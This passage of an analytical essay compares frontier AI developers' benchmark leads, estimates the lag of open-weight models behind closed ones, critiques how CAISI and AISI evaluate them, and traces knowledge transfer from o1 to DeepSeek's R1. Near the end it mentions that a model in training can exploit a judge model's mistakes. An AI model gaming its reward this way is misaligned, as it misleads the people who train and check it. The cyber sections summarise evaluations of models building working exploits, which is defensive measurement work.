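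Anthropic would gain from a similar change. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, so the model does not appear among the record-setters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month, seemed about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, though slightly worse. That comparison covers only one skill, and GPT-5.5 did better on individual cyber tasks. If Mythos was nevertheless ahead of every OpenAI model from the day Anthropic announced it, Anthropic's latest spell would start 63 days earlier and OpenAI's share would fall to 75 per cent.

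Making these changes one at a time puts OpenAI's share between 75 and 87 per cent. The finding that one company led for most of the period is therefore much more reliable than any claim about who led in a given month. The median stay in the lead, seven weeks, is less reliable because it includes leads that cannot be distinguished from ties in Epoch's data.

For autumn 2026, the evidence comes from other indices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have been added to the index first, even though it was released a day later. If leads were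 counted by release date, as Epoch counts them, Gemini 4 Carbon would never have led.

Claude Fable 5.2 was still the frontier model on 3 December in Sebastian Raschka's comparison, which uses the Progress Index. By then it had led for at least 24 days, including 16 after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. This lead cannot be added directly to the ECI count, because another company might have ranked first on a different index.

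In Anthropic's own results for November, its model Claude Fable 5.2 did not lead on every test. It scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9. Some users prefer a model that is no longer at the frontier. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, because the newer model had become less useful in many ways.

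### Late entrants and companies that fell back

Only three companies have led the ECI since GPT-4, but others have come close. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and Meta has released language models throughout the period. The next table shows where xAI and Meta stood on the day each model came out, with backward-looking lags, using Epoch AI's September scores.

| Model | Company | Release | ECI | Points behind the frontier | Lag in days |
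|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | xAI | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 | 91 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 9 April 2025 | 139.1 | 5.6 | 113 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 | 91 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 209 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 188 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 33 |
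| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 6 April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 | 206 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 | 141 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 210 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 181 |

xAI is the strongest case of a newcomer catching up. About two years after the company was founded, its Grok 4 model was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro, too small a gap on the index to show reliably which was better. A company that starts late can evidently reach the front if it has enough money and can hire people who know how to train large models. Hanson's forecast depends on this being possible, because one developer could dominate much more easily if the field had only one or two able competitors.

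xAI found it harder to stay there. The table shows its lag only on release days, which understates how far behind it was between releases. On 16 February 2026, the day before Grok 4.20 came out, the company's best model with a score was still Grok 4, and its lag had reached 306 days. Grok 4.20 cut that to 91 days, but the two Grok models released in the summer of 2026 were each more than six months behind.

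The release date for Grok 3 may overstate xAI's lag. Epoch AI dates the release of both Grok 3 and the smaller Grok-3 mini to 9 April 2025, but dates the publication of Grok-3 mini to 19 February. If Grok 3 was also published then, a seven-week delay in making it available to testers explains almost half of its lag.

Meta, by contrast, fell further behind. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was only a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a lag of 33 days, the closest Meta came to the lead in this period. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick trailed by 11.6 points, at a time when OpenAI and its closest rivals were gaining quickly from reasoning models. It scored barely higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was by then more than nine months old.

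After Llama 4, Meta reorganised its AI research and for a year released no model that improved on Maverick's score. By 7 April 2026 the company was 572 days behind, or about 19 months. The next day it released Muse Spark, a closed model, and the lag fell to 141 days. A large company can therefore recover most of its lost ground with a single release, but the drop doesn't show how long the work took, since Meta had presumably been closing the gap in private for months.

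Muse Spark's position was also less certain than the table suggests. It scored 154.6 points in Epoch's July edition and 152.6 in the September one. The July score would make its lag 118 days instead of 141. When Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* said it might not match the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 8 points below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI.

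Google also lost ground in 2026. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the frontier in February, but Google did not beat that score for almost six months. By 12 August its lag had grown to 244 days. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released the next day, reduced the lag to 161 days. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon competed with Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on the Intelligence Index.

In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a point apart on the ECI, while Google, Meta and xAI were five to seven points behind. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from those three.

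## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, any company or government with enough chips could run the model. The lag of the best open-weight model is therefore a broader test of Robin Hanson's forecast than the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three could stay within weeks of one another while everyone else fell years behind, but anyone able to run the best open-weight model need not be further behind than that model is. Estimates of its lag since late 2025 range from just over one month to ten.

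In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the ECI. For each score, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's headline figure was three months. Epoch counted two models as level if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matched GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. Without that rule, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, after 16 months.

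The gap has varied widely around this average. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed by 5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. That parity ended in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini. A few months later, Epoch AI found that o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek closed much of this gap in January 2025 by publishing R1.

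Epoch AI's later estimate of four months, for January to May 2026, does not clearly show that the gap widened, though Epoch described it as a slight widening. Epoch had changed its calculation to average over days instead of scores, and four months is well inside the interval of the earlier estimate. The average gap in points was also nearly the same, at 7 in the first study and 8 in the second.

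Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Progress Index by between 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo). These lags are measured at release, so averages over time would be longer.

Several other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about level with a closed model six months older. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and got just under five months.

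*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Barry put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October.

| Source | Date | Measure | Sample | Lag |
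|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, averaged over scores | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | May 2026 | Score levels on each benchmark | about 110 gaps | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 (private tests) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without near-ties |
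| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Monthly averages | just under 5 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, at release | Flagship models since 2024 | 2–6 months |

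### Public and private tests

A May 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, used the threshold method, which measures how long open-weight models take to reach each score level after closed ones. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The threshold method tends to give longer gaps than measuring the lag at release, so these figures conflict less with Raschka's two to six months than they seem to. The difference between public and private tests is more informative, because the method was the same for both. If the private tests are accurate, the public ones understate the gap by almost half.

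Some of the eight private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, and the questions in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If this access raised the closed models' scores, they reached each level earlier than they should have, and the gap measured on the private tests is too long. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which gaps to accept into the data, and its human supervisors overruled it in several cases, always to accept more gaps.

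The private tests also cover different skills from the public ones. They include abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics and long programming tasks, while many of the public tests are exams in science, mathematics or general knowledge. Open-weight models could do worse on the private tests because their developers had not seen the questions, or because the models are worse at that kind of work. Distinguishing between these explanations requires public and private tests of the same skill.

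### How CAISI tests models

CAISI's evaluations come closer to this. Like the ECI, they use item response theory, but CAISI applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The probability that model i solves task j is

p(i, j) = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

θ_i is the model's capability, δ_j is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. Because the formula has no slope, it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. For its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

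On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. It gave all models the same budgets and the same agent software, which lets a model use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

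Two of the tests were held out, so developers had little or no chance to train on them. One is PortBench, an unpublished test built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other is a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On six of the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published results, the scores are consistent with DeepSeek's assessment, with V4 Pro averaging 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averaging 87. These six are public tests of mathematics, science and fixing software. V4 Pro trailed on the other three, averaging 41 per cent to Opus 4.6's 56. Those three are PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection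 of hacking puzzles.

The result therefore depends on how much those three tests count. CAISI weights each domain equally, which gives them half the total weight of the nine tests, because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one test each while mathematics has three. This seems defensible, since the mathematics tests are so close to saturation that they barely distinguish between the models. But weighting all nine tests equally would have produced a smaller gap.

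Parts of the evaluation are also hard for outsiders to check. Only CAISI can run PortBench, and V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from a subset of them. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gives GPT-5.5 79 per cent and Opus 4.6 63, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the puzzles, gives them about 85 and 69. CAISI says it averages over tasks differently. The models in its table can still be compared fairly with each other, but V4 Pro's 46 per cent cannot be compared directly with the foundation's scores for other models.

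Much of the apparent disagreement between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four comes from how each organisation turns a score into a date. Epoch had no ECI score for V4 Pro in May, so its estimate for late April is based on Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro. On the ECI, Kimi falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, slightly nearer to GPT-5. Matching Kimi to the nearer model would give a lag of 256 days, or more than eight months. The formula for the backward-looking lag counts from Gemini 3 Pro instead and gives 153 days. Epoch's allowance for near-ties shortens the lag further.

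The same problem affects CAISI's next result. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, to be about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The measured lag thus fell from eight months to six, but GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro on only one of the eight tests that both models took, the hacking puzzles, where it scored 39 per cent to V4 Pro's estimated 32. On the other seven, the two models were within little more than two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was 2 points behind on PortBench.

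CAISI had also changed its set of tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July figure include a new cyber test but not ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. PortBench was the only capability test in the new set that CAISI described as non-public. Because the scores were so similar and the tests had changed, the two-month improvement is weak evidence that the gap was closing.

### Hacking as a separate case

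AISI used two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technical novice to problems for someone with more than ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

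The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole computer network. In the main one, called The Last Ones, the model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for cyber even when new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4 Pro trails the frontier.

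AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall either because it lacks the skill to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. Losing track of long plans would also hurt it in many other kinds of work, so the longer lag on network attacks may have little to do with hacking.

CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Because testers from two governments agree, the four-month lag on shorter tasks is one of the more reliable estimates for any single skill. But neither result shows how long open-weight developers would need to match the closed models of April 2026. On ExploitBench, where models have to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the available goals, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and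 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed that distance, though by how much is disputed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so if the two models were equally capable, it trailed by less than five months at release, compared with Barry's six to seven.

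Fasano and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had justified its own limited release of Mythos by predicting that such skills would spread. They also compare what kinds of things the models can do more than how well they do them. A model can pass the milestone of building a complete attack and still fail at many attacks that Mythos could manage. There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 passed that milestone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's studies, includes one from October in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

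All these lags compare each model's best performance, regardless of cost. On a fixed budget, the open-weight models would compare better. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy about 70 V4 Pro runs, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

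### Why the lag is longer on some tests

Training towards public tests is the most common explanation for the longer lag on private ones. CAISI's two software tests allow a direct check, because SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points behind GPT-5.5, and 42 per cent on PortBench, 36 points behind. Neither model was close to 100 per cent on the public test, so saturation cannot explain much of the difference between the two gaps. Treated as probabilities, the scores give GPT-5.5 odds of success 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times GLM-5.2's on the private one.

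The check is imperfect because rewriting a whole program is a different task from repairing one. CTF-Archive is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, so being able to see a test is evidently not enough to do well on it.

Open-weight models seem to look strongest on the tests that their developers choose to report. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro left out all three of the tests on which the model fell well behind Opus 4.6. Developers have reason both to train for the tests they report and to leave out tests that went badly, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much each contributes. Closed developers have the same incentives, so the effect on the lag depends on whether they act on them less.

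Poor hosting by outside companies explains less of the gap. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them itself and still found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench and by more than 30 on the hacking puzzles. However, it used exam questions to check its scores against the developers' own, and these might not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks with tools.

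Set-up has smaller effects too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in CAISI's mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Errors of this size could add some weeks to the measured lag, and perhaps more on the private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison, several of which rely on outside hosts. They are unlikely to double it.

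The choice of skill has a larger effect on the measured lag. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5, which was then three months old. Kimi was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, 3 points behind on GPQA and slightly ahead on one of the two mathematics tests. It was 15 and 34 points behind on two cyber tests. The lag that month would have been close to zero if measured by the exams, but much longer if measured by the cyber tests.

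But the order of the skills changes. By the following summer, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, according to CAISI's figures. Open-weight models have caught up even faster in coding, going from 15 months behind to only one or two on Artificial Analysis' coding index, according to Dborin. They trailed by about seven months on a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers can apparently close a gap quickly where they concentrate their effort, which would also explain why their models do well on the tests they report.

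The results may still reflect real ability. When GLM-5.3 appeared to match the leading public American models in August 2026, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asked whether the scores were real and suggested that the simplest explanation was the skill Z.ai had built up over more than five years of making GLM models. A developer that trains hard for coding tests may produce a model that is good at coding. The public scores are misleading only if readers take them as a measure of the model's other abilities.

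A cleaner experiment would add new questions of the same type and difficulty to a public benchmark and compare how far each model's score falls on them. Until someone does this across many skills, six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in broad ability in the first half of 2026. The shorter estimates either count near-ties as matches or depend heavily on tests that developers knew about, and the ten-month estimate uses a method that tends to give long gaps.

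### Whether the gap is shrinking

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag and extended it to zero, which it reached on about 3 December. He used this forecast as his title, though he did not quite believe it.

Dborin then repeated the analysis for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis offered. The average lag stayed almost flat. The lag had shrunk enormously on coding but grown moderately on most of the other measures. His average also has problems, since four of the 18 measures are indices that combine several tests, so some results count more than once. But it shows that the falling lag on the Intelligence Index was not typical, and he concluded that whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure.

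On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind by Raschka's count. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index. He chose it because the Intelligence Index's tests change between versions, which makes that index less suitable for long comparisons.

In Raschka's figures, the lag of the best new open-weight model rose and then fell over more than two years, ending almost where it began. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag declines steadily only when counted from R1. In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards on both public and private tests. That comparison ends in May 2026, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

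The most convincing sign of a lasting decline in the lag comes from cybersecurity tests. AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. It used a fixed subset of its short tasks to compare models over time. However, closed models had just improved sharply. AISI counts the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen, and warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A backward-looking measure of the lag is slow to reflect such a jump. Barry's figure of six to seven months in October might be an early sign of the jump, or might differ only because he used another index.

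In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) because they think a single trend line is the wrong way to measure the gap. In each era, a closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. Benchmarks also change from era to era, because developers lose interest in a test once the best models have saturated it. The researchers therefore compared models within each era on tests from that time, and ran the open-weight models on the software and hardware in use when those models came out.

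Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took half as long in each new era as in the one before to catch up with the era's first closed model. The record fits a cycle in which a closed model opens a gap and open-weight models then narrow it. This would explain why the gap nearly vanished in mid-2024, opened with o1 and narrowed again with R1. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two comparisons and the researchers chose the eras, models and tests with hindsight. Catching up with an era's first closed model is also easier than catching up with the frontier, which has since advanced.

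Other cases give a rough check. Meta took 23 months to produce a copy of GPT-3, and even then researchers had to apply for the weights. On plain ECI scores, open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4, seven months to match o1 (with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025), and more than eight months to match GPT-5 (with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026). The wait for a freely available equivalent became much shorter between 2020 and 2025, as Hanson would have expected, but it did not halve again with GPT-5.

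## How ideas and staff pass between developers

Robin Hanson's forecast relied on ideas leaking from one project to another. Followers have caught up faster since 2020, but that doesn't show how they learned what to do. They could have read a rival's paper, downloaded its model or hired someone who had worked on it. They could also have seen that something worked and assigned their own staff to it.

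### Published papers

Developers can pick up each other's ideas from published papers alone, without leaks. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published PPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results instead of giving it examples to copy. In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a variant that needs less computing power, and a year later it had used GRPO to build a model that competed with OpenAI's best.

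Rivals can now learn less from published papers. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers at five AI conferences with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024. The remaining papers describe their methods more fully, but many may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. The count also covers industry as a whole, not just the leading developers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the largest technology companies now depend less on top conferences to get cited, so some may have moved their papers elsewhere.

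Developers' disclosures about their own models are better evidence. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

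Stanford researchers also score companies on transparency. Among the six companies they have scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth (Stanford University, 2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. But these scores are a poor guide to what rivals can learn. DeepSeek ranked in the bottom half in the same year it published one of the most useful training recipes in the field.

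Companies still publish a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Such papers usually reveal less about how to build a stronger model than OpenAI revealed about GPT-3 in 2020. None of these studies counts the withheld methods that a rival would most want, but they all suggest that the leading companies now learn less from each other's papers than they used to.

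### Models that others build on

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1 in January 2025. It built them from open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, so Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek then trained these models further on text generated by R1.

In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli compared an open-weight release to a donation of computing. He said a company that would otherwise have spent $20 million on training could adapt such a model for about a thousand dollars. These are round numbers from a conversation, and an adapted model usually improves only on a narrow range of tasks.

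Lambert wrote in *Open models recap* that by the summer of 2026 many companies were adapting Qwen and GLM models in this way for specialised work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could bring larger gains but was harder to use, because it needed a whole server of the newest chips just to load the weights. Lambert guessed that it might take an extra month before people could adapt it at scale.

Building on a downloaded model can bring a weak developer to within months of the frontier. It explains much less about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking each other, because none of them releases the weights of its best models. They can still learn from open-weight developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that richer and poorer developers copy each other, and that a rich company can use a poorer rival's published idea at least as well as the rival can.

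### Staff who change employer

Some leading developers were founded by people who had left another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral came from Meta, where they had helped write the Llama paper, and the third came from Google DeepMind. In a conversation recorded before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Fanelli said that Mistral's model was better than Llama for its size, but that Anthropic had matched only GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. He took this as a sign that a departing team's knowledge quickly goes out of date. Anthropic then overtook GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, which suggests that its staff could also make new advances themselves.

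Established companies hire from each other too. The Information (2026) reported on 17 June that Noam Shazeer, a Google DeepMind researcher whose work underlies modern language models, was joining OpenAI. He had left Google before, in 2021, to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. This single case doesn't show how many people move in a year or what they bring with them.

In 2025 Meta hired many researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI wrote on 7 April 2026 that the results remained to be seen. Meta released Muse Spark the next day and closed most of the gap with the leading developers, but by July the gap had widened again. Hiring may therefore help a company return to the leading group but not stay there. However, Meta was also spending heavily on chips, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

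Pay tends to draw researchers towards the companies already in front, so staff movement can widen a gap as well as close it. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. But Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

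Companies also recruit from universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. These hires bring new ideas into companies but don't carry one company's secrets to another.

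California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival. Trade-secret law still lets a company sue someone who takes confidential code or documents. Shawn Wang said that people who leave cannot take intellectual property but can take what they learned. He thought that most ideas spread this way, or through talk at San Francisco parties among people who had studied or worked together.

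Courts can deal with copied files more easily than with what an employee remembers. An engineer who knows that a promising method failed at one company can save the next one months of work, and the old employer would struggle to prove that the engineer had passed this on. Some knowledge is still hard to transfer, because training a very large model takes specialists in algorithms, hardware and running huge clusters of chips. Someone who leaves with a good idea may find that the new employer lacks the other specialists needed to use it.

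### Showing that something works

Even when a developer keeps its method secret, its success shows rivals that the goal can be reached, and they put more effort into reaching it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. According to Ben Cottier, GPT-3 had this effect on Google and DeepMind.

In the best-documented example, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design published its own program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2.

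The academics closed most of the gap in about seven months. They had more than a demonstration to work from, because DeepMind had described the main components. The remaining ten-point gap may reflect details that DeepMind had not shared, but the team also had far less money than DeepMind and might have fallen short even with the full method.

Epoch AI notes that even a rival who understood a new model perfectly on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get everything they needed from rivals.

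### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave rivals several useful facts. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The model's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI also published sample chains of thought and described how o1 learned to correct mistakes and switch approaches.

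OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm or training data. It also hid the full chains of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. In a public talk posted on 4 October, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of its researchers again discussed reinforcement learning, breaking problems into steps and correcting errors. A competitor could tell which family of methods to try and that putting more resources into it would improve results, but still had to find out what to reward, how to run the training and how good the starting model needed to be.

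DeepSeek showed a smaller reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, less than twelve weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview. It published R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full o1. OpenAI had reported 44.6 per cent for o1-preview.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained R1. The company first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, rewarding it only for a correct final answer and for setting out its work in the required format. A program could check mathematics answers and run code against test cases. DeepSeek did not have another AI model judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

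For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the format reward is the same for all. If four of the 16 answers are correct, A_i is about 1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

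DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, producing about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek had not given it worked examples at this stage. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to make R1.

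GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, reduced the compute needed for training but was probably not essential. PPO, an older method, uses a second model to predict how well a partly written answer will score. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and GRPO does without it. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning.

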